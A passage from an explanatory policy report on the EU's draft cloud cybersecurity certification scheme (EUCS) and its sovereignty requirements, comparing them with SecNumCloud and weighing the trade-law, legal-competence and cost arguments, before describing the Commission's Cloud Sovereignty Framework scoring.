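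| CS-EL2 | Substantial | Business-critical data and systems | A small team with known techniques and limited resources |
| CS-EL3 | High | Mission-critical data and systems | A highly skilled team with significant resources |
| CS-EL4 | High | Particularly sensitive data | A highly skilled team, possibly with the resources of a state |

At CS-EL4, the state's resources included any of its laws that might conflict with EU law. ENISA thus treated a foreign court order as something an attacker could use, and it wanted providers to avoid this risk entirely, not just reduce it. In this way, ENISA fitted jurisdiction into a law that defines its assurance levels by the strength of cyberattacks.

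CS-EL4 was for data whose breach would probably harm public order, public safety, human life or health, or the protection of intellectual property. France used nearly the same definition in its SREN law a year later. ENISA's examples include medical secrecy and trade secrets, so the category was broad enough to include the Frankfurt hospital's patient files and many manufacturers' production methods.

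### The top level compared with SecNumCloud

ENISA put the sovereignty requirements into Annex J of the draft, in four groups. PUA-01 covered the primacy of EU law, PUA-02 operation in the EU, PUA-03 access by staff and suppliers, and PUA-04 control of the provider. For the two lower levels, the annex required only that contracts be under the law of a member state and leave disputes to EU courts.

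| Subject | CS-EL3 | CS-EL4 | SecNumCloud 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | At least one option entirely in the EU | Everything in the EU, except listed support work and exceptional cases | Data and administration in the EU; listed support work may be elsewhere |
| Staff with access to customer data | In the EU, or supervised by someone there | Same as CS-EL3 | Administration only from the EU |
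| Requests from non-EU authorities | Contract must rule them out | Provider must also take measures to ensure it disregards them | No separate clause in section 19.6 |
| Provider's seat | No rule | Registered office and global headquarters in the EU | Seat, central administration and main establishment in the EU |
| Foreign owners | No rule | No control, alone or together | At most 24% each and 39% in total; no veto |
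| Supplier that stops supplying | No rule in Annex J | No rule in Annex J | Operating autonomy, or a supplier that is itself qualified |

An American-owned provider could have qualified for CS-EL3, but only by promising in its contracts to consider only requests made under EU or member state law. ENISA intended American authorities to ask a member state for help instead of going to the provider, but the promise would not have bound an American court. At CS-EL4, the ownership rule made the promise easier to keep.

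SecNumCloud caps shareholdings, whereas ENISA used *effective control*, a concept from EU merger law that means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company. The two tests can give different results. If an American company owns 30% of a provider with no special rights, and a French family owns the rest, the provider exceeds SecNumCloud's cap but would probably have met ENISA's rule. If an American company instead owns 24% of a listed provider, and shareholders with only 45% of the votes usually attend general meetings, the American company has about 53% of the votes cast. Its 24% stake is within SecNumCloud's caps but might well count as effective control.

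ENISA's test is harder to evade and already has case law behind it, but applying it takes more legal work. The draft was also inconsistent about who would do this work. The introduction to Annex J assigns it to a government authority, because assessment bodies usually lack the legal and financial expertise, while the notes on PUA-04 assign it to the assessment bodies that issue "high" certificates.

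SecNumCloud appears to be stricter about suppliers than Annex J. The annex let a supplier's engineers access the system if an employee in the EU supervised them and could forbid each action in real time, whereas ANSSI requires that a non-EU supplier have no technical means of obtaining the data. A service like S3NS could therefore probably have met Annex J, although nobody tested this.

Later in 2023, another unofficial draft had a level called "high+". Skadden's *Latest Draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme* (2023) reports that only providers at this level would have had to keep data in the EU. This may have been less of a concession than it seemed, because the May draft had already limited the strict location rule to CS-EL4 and used the label "H+" in its notes on ownership.

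### What the 2024 draft removed and kept

The next known draft, V1.0.413, is dated 22 March 2024. ENISA deleted Annex J and returned to three levels without a split at the top. AFME's *European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2024), a position paper from an association of European financial firms, lists three provisions that had gone:

- Providers had to operate the service from the EU and keep all customer data there.
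- Only employees in the EU could have access to customer data.
- Providers that handled sensitive data needed their global headquarters in the EU.

The rule on contracts stayed at all three levels. AFME wanted to limit it to customers based in the EU, because a non-EU bank often signs one cloud contract for its whole group under its home country's law. With the rule in place, the bank might need an addendum under EU law for its European subsidiaries, and a dispute could involve two legal systems.

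Providers also had to disclose their jurisdiction and where they process, store and back up data. For the "high" level, they would have to file an *International Company Profile Attestation* (ICPA), according to the American think tank R Street Institute (2024). It lists the jurisdictions a provider is subject to, and customers receive this information. Member states could add sovereignty requirements to the attestation, and customers could put these into their contracts, but a provider that failed to meet them would still keep its certificate.

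### Excluding a provider or informing a buyer

Under the May 2023 draft, the Frankfurt hospital's provider could not have obtained a CS-EL4 certificate, however well it did in penetration tests, because it is the German subsidiary of an American company. If Germany had used NIS2 to require that level for hospitals, the hospital would have had to change providers.

Under the March 2024 draft, the same subsidiary could have obtained a "high" certificate and an attestation that names American law. The hospital could then have accepted the risk, encrypted its files with its own keys or chosen another provider. A ministry that wanted to exclude the subsidiary would have had to write the exclusion into its own tender.

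The draft had moved from the French approach to the German one, and it shared a weakness with C5. An American-owned provider and a European one would both have held a "high" certificate, and a customer who didn't read the attestation would have seen no difference between them.

The exclusion was also less absolute than some reports suggested. Annex J ruled out non-EU control, but an American company could have taken part, for example through a joint venture led by a European partner. *EU drops sovereignty requirements*, a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News, describes an earlier draft as requiring American companies to set up a joint venture with a European one, but Annex J does not mention joint ventures.

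### Could France keep its own rules?

If the EU adopted the 2024 draft, France might lose SecNumCloud without gaining an EU equivalent of its section 19.6.

The Commission replied that France could keep its immunity requirements. In March 2024 it told member states that, in its legal service's view, the Cybersecurity Act does not cover the risk of foreign authorities gaining access to data through extraterritorial laws. Countries could therefore have national schemes that covered only immunity requirements and, in justified cases, demand that providers meet these on top of holding an EUCS certificate.

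In its *French non-paper on EUCS addressed to the CLS* (2024), an informal position paper dated 11 April, France asked the Council's Legal Service for a second opinion. It asked whether the Act fully harmonises cybersecurity certification, whether the Act really leaves out access under extraterritorial laws, and whether a country could require both certificates for certain sensitive data. France pointed out that a scheme under the Act must protect data against "unauthorised" access and disclosure.

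France had good reason to ask, because its remaining national rules could have lost their legal basis if a court later disagreed with the Commission's lawyers. Their view that the Act does not cover the risk is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier request for immunity requirements in a scheme under the same Act.

### Which governments wanted what

The table shows the main documented positions. Bômont is the source for all of them except the French paper of April 2024.

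| Date | Governments | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, joined by Italy, Spain and Germany | Supported the sovereignty requirement |
| July 2022 | Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden | Signed a joint non-paper against it |
| September 2022 | Germany | Called for a political discussion of the scheme |
| December 2023 | Twelve member states, led by the Netherlands | Opposed the requirement in the 2023 draft |
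| April 2024 | France | Asked the Council's Legal Service about national rules |

The opponents mainly argued that the requirement was political and did not belong in a technical scheme. According to Inside Privacy's *Implications of the EU Cybersecurity Scheme for Cloud Services*, Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands also wanted to move the issue to the Council, where ministers could decide it.

Germany's position is the hardest to follow. It first sided with France and then called for a political debate. By then it was no longer pressing for quick adoption, though it hadn't necessarily changed its mind. Its later aims are less clear, but the BSI's subsequent decision to keep sovereignty criteria out of C5 would fit with support for a purely technical EUCS.

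Some of the opponents may have moved closer to France since then. Denmark announced in June 2025 that it would begin moving government systems from Microsoft to open-source software, and the Dutch parliament has discussed proposals for at least 30% of government systems to rely on Dutch or European clouds. Both countries now show more concern about dependence on American providers than they did in 2022, though neither step commits them to a sovereignty requirement in EUCS.

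### Letters from providers and users

Companies and associations wrote to the EU before nearly every important meeting. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and American industry associations objected in June 2022. Thirteen associations of cloud providers and users also objected on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Industry concerned about ENISA's proposed cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services* (2022). In November 2023, the European Banking Federation's *Joint Statement on EUCS* (2023) criticised the rules on headquarters, ownership and governance, and called for a purely technical scheme.

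On the other side, many European providers urged ENISA in July 2022 not to give in to pressure. When the March 2024 draft appeared, a group of European companies protested in a letter published in Global Security Mag's *EUCS* that moving sovereignty requirements into the ICPA would not protect sensitive data or overcome market fragmentation. Agence Europe's *Several European industrial giants up in arms* reports that Cigref, an association for the digital leaders of large French companies, called the draft "unacceptable" in a letter to the Commission's president on 11 April. The Open Internet Project's *EUCS* (2024) backed Cigref.

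The financial sector supported the same draft. The associations of Europe's stock exchanges, clearing houses and securities depositories asked for it to be adopted quickly in FESE's *Joint Associations' Letter* (2024), and Insurance Europe's *EUCS* (2024) welcomed the return to technical requirements. On 17 June 2024, the day before a decisive meeting, 26 industry groups asked the EU not to discriminate against American providers, according to *EU cybersecurity label should not discriminate against Big Tech, European groups say*, a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News.

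Large customers were on both sides of the dispute, so it was not simply between European and American providers. CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure providers in Europe, did not join the protest against the 2024 draft. Instead, CISPE (2024) urged governments to agree on a final text at their meeting on 15 April.

### How the scheme could stall

ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) describes how a scheme becomes law:

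1. The Commission asks ENISA to prepare a scheme.
2. ENISA writes a draft with a working group, which normally takes 9 to 12 months, and invites public comments.
3. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), which consists of national authorities, gives its opinion on the revised draft.
4. ENISA sends the final candidate to the Commission, which turns it into a draft *implementing act*, a binding regulation that fills in the details of an existing law. The public can comment again.
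5. A committee of member state representatives gives its opinion, and the Commission adopts the act.

EUCS stalled at the third step. The ECCG only advises, so a few unhappy governments cannot formally veto a draft there. But governments also sit on the committee in the fifth step. According to Eckhardt and Hoffmann, if this committee rejects the draft, the Commission must change the text or turn to an appeal committee, and if the appeal committee also rejects it, the Commission may not adopt it. The Commission therefore had little to gain from ignoring a serious split in the ECCG.

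The ECCG was due to approve the scheme on 18 June 2024, but the item was dropped from the agenda the weekend before. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* cites several sources who said this was because the Commission had not yet explained which sovereignty criteria countries could add at national level. France had raised essentially the same question in April. According to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain*, the Commission was still drafting its guidelines in July and had not set a date for another meeting. In September, the Council urged the Commission to speed up.

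The current Act sets no binding deadline for finishing a scheme, although the Commission's proposed revision would introduce one. ENISA has also found other schemes easier. One of them, EUCC, covers products such as firewalls and smart cards and built on a long-established international standard. Philippe Blot, deputy head of ENISA's certification unit, said in the agency's 2025 publication that EUCC is mostly about *how* to certify, while a cloud scheme also raises the question of whether to cover only technical measures.

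### Where EUCS stands in late 2026

EUCS is still a draft. The Commission has not adopted the implementing act needed to bring it into force, although several websites describe it as in force already. In June 2026, ENISA's certification site still listed the December 2020 text as a "Draft Candidate Scheme". The European Commission's web page *EU cybersecurity certification framework* presented EUCC as the first adopted scheme in May 2026 and did not mention a cloud scheme.

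The March 2024 draft is the latest known version. *European Cybersecurity certification scheme for Cloud Services and compatibility with EU regulations*, by the industry association Eurosmart, describes it as on hold. ENISA had not officially published the draft by June 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *EUCS controversial data sovereignty issues continue to drive debate for cloud services*, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaked copies.

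No provider can have an EUCS certificate today, even if it advertises one. It may have prepared for the scheme or had its service checked against a draft, but customers who need official proof still have to ask for a C5 report, a SecNumCloud qualification or another national equivalent. Member states also can't yet use NIS2 to make an EU cloud certificate compulsory.

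## How strong are the arguments for and against sovereignty levels?

The case for a sovereignty level is good for a small amount of very sensitive data but much weaker for the cloud market as a whole. A foreign court order is a real risk to confidentiality, but deciding which governments to keep out is a political choice, so Parliament and the Council should make it. The objections about trade law and cost have some merit, though opponents tend to overstate them.

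### Is a foreign court order a security risk?

CNIL argued in July 2024 that customers need a way to recognise cloud providers that don't carry the risk of having an American parent company, a risk it considers unacceptable for the most sensitive data. ENISA had removed the immunity requirements from the EUCS draft a few months earlier, and CNIL complained that providers could no longer use EUCS to prove they were free of this risk, even at the highest level and even as an option.

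The Cybersecurity Act gives this argument some support. Eckhardt and Hoffmann point out that it defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could harm IT systems, their users or other people. Patients at the Frankfurt hospital would lose their privacy whether criminals or American investigators read their files.

Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands replied in a joint paper that the GDPR already regulates personal data, so disputes about foreign access to such data should be settled under it. They preferred to strengthen control over data through general laws such as the Data Act. The GDPR argument isn't very convincing by itself, because the GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data secure, and nobody concludes from this that a cloud certificate should leave out encryption.

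A better objection is that European laws also allow access to data without the customer's consent. BSA (2021), an American software association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, raised this about a draft of SecNumCloud. The draft required providers to list the risks from extraterritorial laws that allow customers' data to be collected without their consent. BSA pointed out that this description also fits France's 2015 intelligence law, under which French services gather information "in France and abroad". ITIF's *The EU's Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025) makes a similar point about the EU's e-evidence regulation. If access is "unauthorised" whenever the customer hasn't agreed to it, a French order breaches confidentiality as much as an American one does. Yet in its May 2023 draft, ENISA treated only non-EU laws as a threat.

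There are good reasons to treat them differently. The hospital can challenge a German order in a German court, and its patients can vote for the parliament that writes German law. But these reasons concern legitimacy and legal remedies, which a penetration tester can't assess. An auditor can establish which laws a provider is subject to and whether it can decrypt its customers' data, so this information belongs in a security certificate, while someone with a political mandate has to decide which governments count as attackers.

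### Would immunity rules make data safer?

Eurosmart wants an additional "High+" certification level, where the provider's legal status and the trustworthiness of its staff would protect customers from extraterritorial laws. Trusted employees would approve administrators' important actions, and the provider would log those actions. Eurosmart also expects these rules to make services more resilient, because European companies would depend less on people and firms outside Europe.

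Opponents reply that the rules would make data less safe. Bauer and Lamprecht, in *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements* (2023), argue that European customers would lose proven global tools for detecting and preventing attacks. BSA says security could suffer because security teams notice attacks by comparing traffic from many countries in real time, round-the-clock support needs staff in several time zones, and copies of data in distant places survive damage to one site. Eckhardt and Hoffmann add that localisation may require more qualified staff, who are hard to find, and more data centres, each of which gives attackers another target.

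Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. The EU is large enough to keep one copy of the data in Finland and another in Portugal, and engineers can work night shifts, although that costs more. BSA's point about time zones also concerns where people work, not who owns the provider, so a French company with engineers in Montreal would have the same problem.

The argument about detecting attacks is stronger. A hyperscaler sees attacks on many customers and can use what it learns from one to protect the others. An isolated service such as S3NS can still receive warnings and updates from Google, but it can't let Google monitor its systems the way Google monitors its own cloud. The same isolation keeps the customer's data out of reach of American courts, so the customer can't have both that protection and Google's monitoring in full.

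The immunity rules would have added to the ordinary security requirements, so a provider at the top level would still have had to withstand a highly skilled team of attackers. But the rules might have excluded providers with better defences than those that qualified. The hyperscalers plausibly have the best defences because of their size, but both sides argue mostly from how attacks and court orders work and give few figures on how often intruders succeed at American and European providers.

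Eckhardt and Hoffmann also report an objection by the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, who doubts that providers with business in the United States can always keep a promise of immunity. They infer that the requirements would be partly ineffective "and therefore ultimately unnecessary". That doesn't follow, because partial protection can still be worth having. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that a rule can serve its purpose if it merely makes unjustified access harder.

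Whether a customer benefits from immunity to foreign law depends on who is likely to want its data. Foreign disclosure orders for European business data seem to be rare, so a typical hospital is probably in more danger from criminals and should care most about the provider's ordinary security. A foreign ministry holds files that other governments would like to read, so it could reasonably give up some of a hyperscaler's advantages to keep those governments from obtaining them.

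### Do the rules breach trade commitments?

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) treaty on services. Its *national treatment* rule forbids countries from treating foreign services and suppliers less favourably than similar domestic ones. The rule applies only in sectors that a country has agreed to open, so its effect on sovereignty levels depends largely on what the EU promised.

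ITIF's *France's "Sovereignty Requirements" for Cybersecurity Services Violate WTO Trade Law* (2022) states that the EU opened "computer and related services" almost completely, with exceptions for Malta and Slovakia, and told the WTO that this category includes cloud computing. BSA reads the EU's list of commitments in much the same way. Eckhardt and Hoffmann are more careful and only assume for the sake of argument that the commitments apply, because a proper check would be complicated.

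If the commitments do apply, ownership rules are hard to reconcile with them. Suppose a French and an American provider pass the same penetration tests, but only the French one gets the certificate because the American one exceeds the ownership cap. The American provider then loses customers because of its origin. BSA adds that WTO panels have found very similar rules in breach, and cites a case about China's restrictions on distributing publications and audiovisual products.

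Location rules apply to French and foreign providers alike, but GATS also covers discrimination in effect, and a foreign provider is more likely to have to build new data centres to comply. ITIF also argues that these rules restrict *market access*, which is a separate commitment. The WTO treated a US ban on internet gambling services from Antigua as a quota of zero, which breached that commitment. A rule that providers must store and process data in the EU likewise stops them from serving European customers from abroad.

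ITIF's third argument is weaker. ITIF claims that France would breach its duty to treat all trading partners alike if it admitted German providers and excluded American ones, but GATS lets the members of an economic union such as the EU favour each other.

Public contracts mostly fall under another treaty with similar rules and exceptions, the Government Procurement Agreement (GPA), whose signatories include the EU, the United States and Japan. A sovereignty requirement for ministries would therefore raise questions under the GPA, while one for private hospitals or power companies would raise them under GATS. In June 2023 the American ambassador to the WTO said that the EU had accepted GPA obligations for cloud services and called on it to review EUCS.

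#### The privacy exception

Both treaties allow exceptions. Under GATS, a country may take measures that are "necessary" to enforce its laws on the privacy of personal data. A measure isn't necessary if a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available and would serve the same purpose. The measure also must not be a disguised restriction on trade.

An obvious alternative, encryption with keys held by the customer, would protect the hospital's backups without excluding any provider, but it would do less for the records that the hospital processes in the cloud. The EU could therefore defend a narrow rule for sensitive personal data in active use more easily than a rule for everything a hospital stores. For non-personal data, such as a manufacturer's production methods, the EU would need another exception. The public order exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to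 a fundamental interest of society.

ITIF calls the privacy defence "specious" because it thinks people are no better protected from surveillance by European governments. That goes too far, but the EU would still have to explain why the United States is safe enough to receive personal data under the Commission's 2023 decision, while an American-owned company in Frankfurt isn't safe enough to store it. CNIL's answer is that the most sensitive data need more protection than the rest. This is reasonable, but it again supports only a narrow rule.

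Some supporters of sovereignty levels have also made them harder to defend against trade objections. CNIL complained that EUCS without immunity criteria would neither stimulate the supply of European cloud services nor help European providers win public contracts. A lawyer for the American side could quote this as evidence that the rules exist to protect an industry.

Eckhardt and Hoffmann found no WTO ruling on the privacy exception, and they cite trade scholars who say countries have rarely succeeded with the general exceptions. The EU therefore could not count on winning a WTO case.

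#### The security exception

GATS also lets countries protect their "essential security interests", which they are largely free to define, but only in certain situations. The most relevant is "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed, and accepted Russia's restrictions on the transit of Ukrainian trade because the two countries were in a serious crisis. In 2022 another panel rejected the American tariffs on steel and aluminium because it saw no situation comparable to war.

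The worry that American authorities might one day demand European data seems closer to the steel case. The EU could cite Russia's war against Ukraine, but it would then have to explain how excluding Amazon helps it respond to that war.

France has reportedly replied that the United States has similar rules. The American government approves cloud services for its agencies through FedRAMP, which at its highest level restricts where the agencies' data may be held. ITIF calls these location rules misguided too, but notes that FedRAMP covers only government work and that foreign firms have obtained approval at that level. FedRAMP is therefore a reasonable precedent for location rules on state data, but a poor one for a cap on foreign ownership that could affect hospitals and power companies.

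A WTO case might not settle much, because the United States appealed against the steel ruling in January 2023 and has blocked the system that would hear such appeals. Retaliation is the more immediate risk. ITIF wants the American government to open an investigation under section 301 of its Trade Act, which could lead to fees or restrictions on European service companies. Ownership caps for private customers probably conflict with the EU's commitments, but the case law doesn't justify declaring a violation outright, as ITIF's title does.

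### Can the Commission decide this on its own?

Eckhardt and Hoffmann argue that the Commission can't introduce sovereignty requirements through an implementing act, which is how it would adopt EUCS. The EU's Court of Justice has held that Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements of a law themselves and may leave only the details to the Commission. An element is essential if it requires political choices between conflicting interests. They say rules on headquarters, ownership and data location require such choices because they could change the whole European cloud market, provoke trading partners and limit which providers companies may use.

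The best reply is that Parliament and the Council have already made the essential choices. The Cybersecurity Act requires schemes to protect data against unauthorised access, and Eckhardt and Hoffmann concede that the Act doesn't expressly limit schemes to technical details. The court said in 1992 that only provisions which give shape to the fundamental guidelines of EU policy are essential. On this view, ENISA was merely working out what protection against unauthorised access requires, and an optional level wouldn't force anyone to do anything.

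This reply is good enough for disclosure rules, but extending it to ownership rules requires a very broad reading of "unauthorised". Under the Act, schemes set requirements for the "security functionalities" of a service, and it would be odd to describe a list of shareholders as one. The governments have also been arguing about the question since at least 2022, which is some evidence that it is more than a detail. No court has ruled on EUCS, but the Commission would take a serious risk by adopting ownership rules under the present Act.

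CNIL can be right that foreign access is a security risk even if addressing it requires a decision by Parliament. A law would also come with an impact assessment, which Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands had asked for. But even with such a law, France could keep stricter rules for data that really concern the security of the state, because national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

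### How voluntary is a certificate?

Supporters often answer objections by pointing out that certification is voluntary. But NIS2 offers two ways to make it compulsory.

Under Article 24, a member state may require "essential" and "important" organisations to use only certified services. Essential organisations include many energy, transport, finance and healthcare companies as well as public administrations. Important ones include postal services, food companies and manufacturers. The Commission can also require this of whole categories of organisations if it finds their cybersecurity inadequate. Eckhardt and Hoffmann object that the directive doesn't make clear when cybersecurity is inadequate or who decides.

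Germany was preparing to use the first route. A July 2024 draft of its NIS2 law would have let the interior ministry require certain organisations to use certified products and services, after checking whether enough were available.

Public buyers can achieve the same result without such an order by requiring the certificate in their tenders. Certification would still be voluntary for an American provider, but without it the provider could lose every power company or ministry as a customer in a country that demanded it. ITIF therefore describes the framework as a barrier to entry in practice.

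That fairly describes what the May 2023 draft could have done. It fits the March 2024 draft much less well, because an American-owned provider could have obtained even the highest certificate under that draft. Making the certificate compulsory would therefore not in itself have excluded foreign providers.

The pressure to get certified may also grow without any formal duty. TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers* reports that the Commission's January 2026 proposal would let an organisation use a certificate for its own cybersecurity to show that it complies with NIS2. Organisations will often choose this over proving compliance point by point.

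Opponents are therefore right that calling a sovereignty level voluntary is a weak defence of it. The sensible response is to limit which groups can be forced to use it. Eckhardt and Hoffmann would have Parliament and the Council define these groups and would reconsider the Commission's power to do so.

### What would the rules cost?

Bauer and Lamprecht, of the trade policy think tank ECIPE, have produced the best-known estimate of what sovereignty requirements would cost the EU economy. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, funded the study. They assumed that the 2023 drafts would shut non-EU providers out of the top level, then estimated the losses if customers gave up their existing cloud capacity and missed later growth in capacity and productivity.

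The study's three scenarios differ in how many sectors would have to use the top level. The five-year figures come mainly from Bauer and Lamprecht's breakdown by country.

| Sectors covered | Annual loss of EU GDP within about two years | Annual loss after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | €610 billion (3.9%) | €572 billion |
| Medium | €317 billion (2.0%) | €555 billion |
| Narrow | €29 billion (0.2%) | €537 billion |

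These numbers are hard to believe. The entire European cloud market was worth about €87 billion in 2022, according to Eckhardt and Hoffmann, and the first figure is seven times that. This is possible because companies use the cloud to do other, more valuable work, but it means the result depends almost entirely on how much productivity the study assumes companies would lose. In the broad scenario, Cyprus would lose 10.2% of its GDP within two years, which is on the scale of a severe economic crisis.

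The five-year figures are even stranger. After two years, the loss in the broad scenario is 21 times the loss in the narrow one. After five years, the two are almost the same, because the narrow loss has grown eighteenfold while the broad one has shrunk a little. Bauer and Lamprecht attribute the lasting losses to Europe's inability to benefit from global innovation. But in the narrow scenario, only a few sectors and highly critical uses would have to leave American clouds, so a furniture maker, for example, could keep using Amazon's newest services.

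The study's assumption that customers would lose American technology altogether also looks too strong now, because S3NS has qualified under SecNumCloud with Google's software. Customers might have to pay more and wait longer for new features, but that is a much smaller loss than having no access at all. The study came out two years before S3NS qualified, so Bauer and Lamprecht couldn't have known about it.

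The more modest claim that sovereignty rules would raise prices and reduce choice is probably correct. Few providers have a SecNumCloud qualification, and the head of ANSSI himself expects higher prices. A customer could also end up depending on a single qualified European provider instead of a hyperscaler.

Sovereignty levels could also save money, because a provider could get one European certificate instead of several national ones. Guaranteed demand might help European companies grow in a market that the hyperscalers dominate. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how large these benefits would be.

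Customers seem to be divided. In a 2024 survey by the German digital association Bitkom, which Eckhardt and Hoffmann cite, 97% of participants attached great importance to a cloud service's performance. Just under 60% said the same about data centres in Germany or the EU or a trustworthy country of origin, and 53% would not consider the United States as a location for data centres. Many customers therefore care where their data are, but a data centre in Frankfurt would satisfy most of them, so the survey is weak evidence of how many would pay extra for a European owner.

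### How good are the compromises?

CNIL and Eurosmart want an optional top level. The certificate would then show whether a provider is American-owned or European-owned, and customers who don't care about this could ignore the level. But a government could use NIS2 to make the level mandatory, and the Commission would still need a clear legal basis for the ownership rules.

Eurosmart's version would let sensitive data leave the EU for countries with equivalent protection, in line with the GDPR. This rule is easier to defend under trade law because it depends on how well a country protects data rather than on the provider's nationality. However, the United States currently meets the GDPR's standard, so this part of the proposal wouldn't keep any data away from American courts.

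The March 2024 draft took the *disclosure only* approach. Eckhardt and Hoffmann propose that the EU adopt EUCS quickly without sovereignty requirements, and that the Commission publish non-binding guidelines on what providers may call a "sovereign" cloud. The EU could add a label, with an outside body checking whether providers meet the guidelines. If the market accepted the guidelines, Parliament and the Council could later write them into law.

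Requiring disclosure would cause little trouble under trade law. BSA accepted that a duty to list risks from *any* country's extraterritorial laws avoids discrimination, though it complained about the work. Disclosure might also add less than it seems to, because the Data Act has required cloud providers since September 2025 to state on their websites which jurisdiction their infrastructure is subject to and how they prevent foreign governments from unlawfully accessing non-personal data. A certificate would mainly add an independent check of those statements.

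The bigger weakness of disclosure is that the person who reads the information often isn't the one harmed if something goes wrong. A hospital chooses the cloud provider and saves money by picking a cheap one, but a foreign authority might then read its patients' files. Eckhardt and Hoffmann describe this problem for cybersecurity in general, and it applies here too. Disclosure works well for a manufacturer that risks its own trade secrets, but less well for organisations that hold other people's medical or criminal records.

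The Commission has chosen a separate instrument for sovereignty, the Cloud and AI Development Act. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 (2026) would also put "non-technical risk", such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier, under a new supply-chain framework. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act* adds that the Commission could designate high-risk suppliers and restrict their role in critical infrastructure.

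Putting the sovereignty rules in the Cloud and AI Development Act solves the problem of competence, because Parliament and the Council would vote on them. It also removes the main reason for delaying EUCS, and TechInformed reports that the Commission expects work on the scheme to resume. The trade dispute remains. In November 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service reported that several EU stakeholders supported the Act, while others, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory. Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecoms operators, welcomes common sovereignty criteria but wants them to be "ambitious but proportionate". It isn't neutral, because it also wants European telecoms companies to lead the new cloud market.

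A separate law could still fail if it only encourages public buyers to consider sovereignty. The EU reformed its procurement rules in 2014 so that buyers would look at more than price, but the European Court of Auditors found in 2023 that the reform had no demonstrable effect. In 2017, the lowest price was still the only criterion in 55% of tenders. A town with a tight budget will probably choose the cheapest adequate cloud unless the law requires otherwise.

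A sovereignty requirement therefore has to be compulsory if it is meant to change what people buy, but because of the costs and trade risks it should apply to as little as possible. Eckhardt and Hoffmann suggest limiting preferences in public procurement to areas where security outweighs price and features, such as intelligence, tax, health and defence data. Under such a law, a public hospital might have to keep its patient records with a European provider but could put its canteen menus on the cheapest cloud.

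## How do the newer German and EU sovereignty criteria grade a cloud service?

Germany and the EU now have criteria that assess sovereignty separately from security. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework gives a service a level from 0 to 4 and a percentage score. The BSI's C3A is a catalogue from which customers choose the criteria they need, so it doesn't produce an overall grade. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) has four levels and would require public bodies to follow them when buying. A service can do well under one and badly under another, mainly because the three treat foreign owners, software and chips differently.

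### The Commission's framework

The Commission wrote its framework for a tender in which it wanted to buy cloud services for the EU's institutions and agencies. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) has eight objectives and grades a service on each of them with a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL):

- **SEAL-0:** Non-EU companies have exclusive control, and only non-EU law governs the service.
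- **SEAL-1:** EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and non-EU companies still have exclusive control.
- **SEAL-2:** EU law is enforceable, but non-EU companies have indirect control and the service depends on them in important ways.
- **SEAL-3:** EU law is enforceable, and non-EU companies have only marginal control.
- **SEAL-4:** The EU has complete control, only EU law applies, and there are no critical dependencies on anyone outside the EU.

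According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. A service with SEAL-4 on seven objectives and SEAL-1 on the eighth is therefore SEAL-1 overall. The buyer sets a minimum level and rejects every offer below it.

The buyer then uses the sovereignty score to compare the remaining offers. For each of the eight objectives, the buyer divides the points a service earned by the maximum and multiplies the result by the objective's weight. The score is the sum of these eight products. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary European company that runs licensed American software. The weights are the Commission's, but the shares of points are invented.

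| Objective | Examples of what it covers | Weight | Share of points earned | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Owners, financing, risk of a takeover | 15% | 70% | 10.5 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to non-EU law | 10% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Data and AI | Encryption keys, data location, origin of AI models | 10% | 75% | 7.5 |
| Operational | Running the service without non-EU help | 15% | 60% | 9.0 |
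| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20% | 30% | 6.0 |
| Technology | Open standards and open source | 15% | 40% | 6.0 |
| Security and compliance | Security monitoring and patching from the EU | 10% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Environmental | Energy use, treatment of old hardware | 5% | 60% | 3.0 |
| **Total** | | 100% | | **58.0** |

The company scores 58%. It loses the most, 14 percentage points, on the supply chain, which has twice the weight of exposure to foreign law. A service that earned nothing on the legal objective would lose only 10 percentage points, and it could make up for them by earning, for example, 80% of the available supply-chain points instead of 30%. The minimum level is meant to limit such trade-offs.

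The Commission says it kept the legal weight low because its procurement procedure already has significant safeguards in that area. That makes sense for this tender, but the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) encourages all public and private organisations to use the framework. A hospital that copied the weights without the safeguards would probably give foreign courts too little attention.

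Some questions affect only the score and not the level, because every possible answer to them counts as SEAL-4. Abilian, the French software company that scored S3NS, has also published an unofficial assessment of AWS. It gives AWS all 200 points for letting customers control their encryption keys, but 0 of 167 for the origin of its intellectual property, which is essentially all outside the EU. The intellectual property answer still counts as SEAL-4, so it can't lower AWS's level.

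A low score on one question can keep a European provider out of the higher levels. Abilian gives Cleura, a provider with a British parent company, only SEAL-2 for exposure to extraterritorial laws, on the grounds that it has no SecNumCloud qualification or similar certificate to prove its immunity. Under the minimum rule, Cleura couldn't get more than SEAL-2 overall, whatever its other answers.

### The €180 million tender

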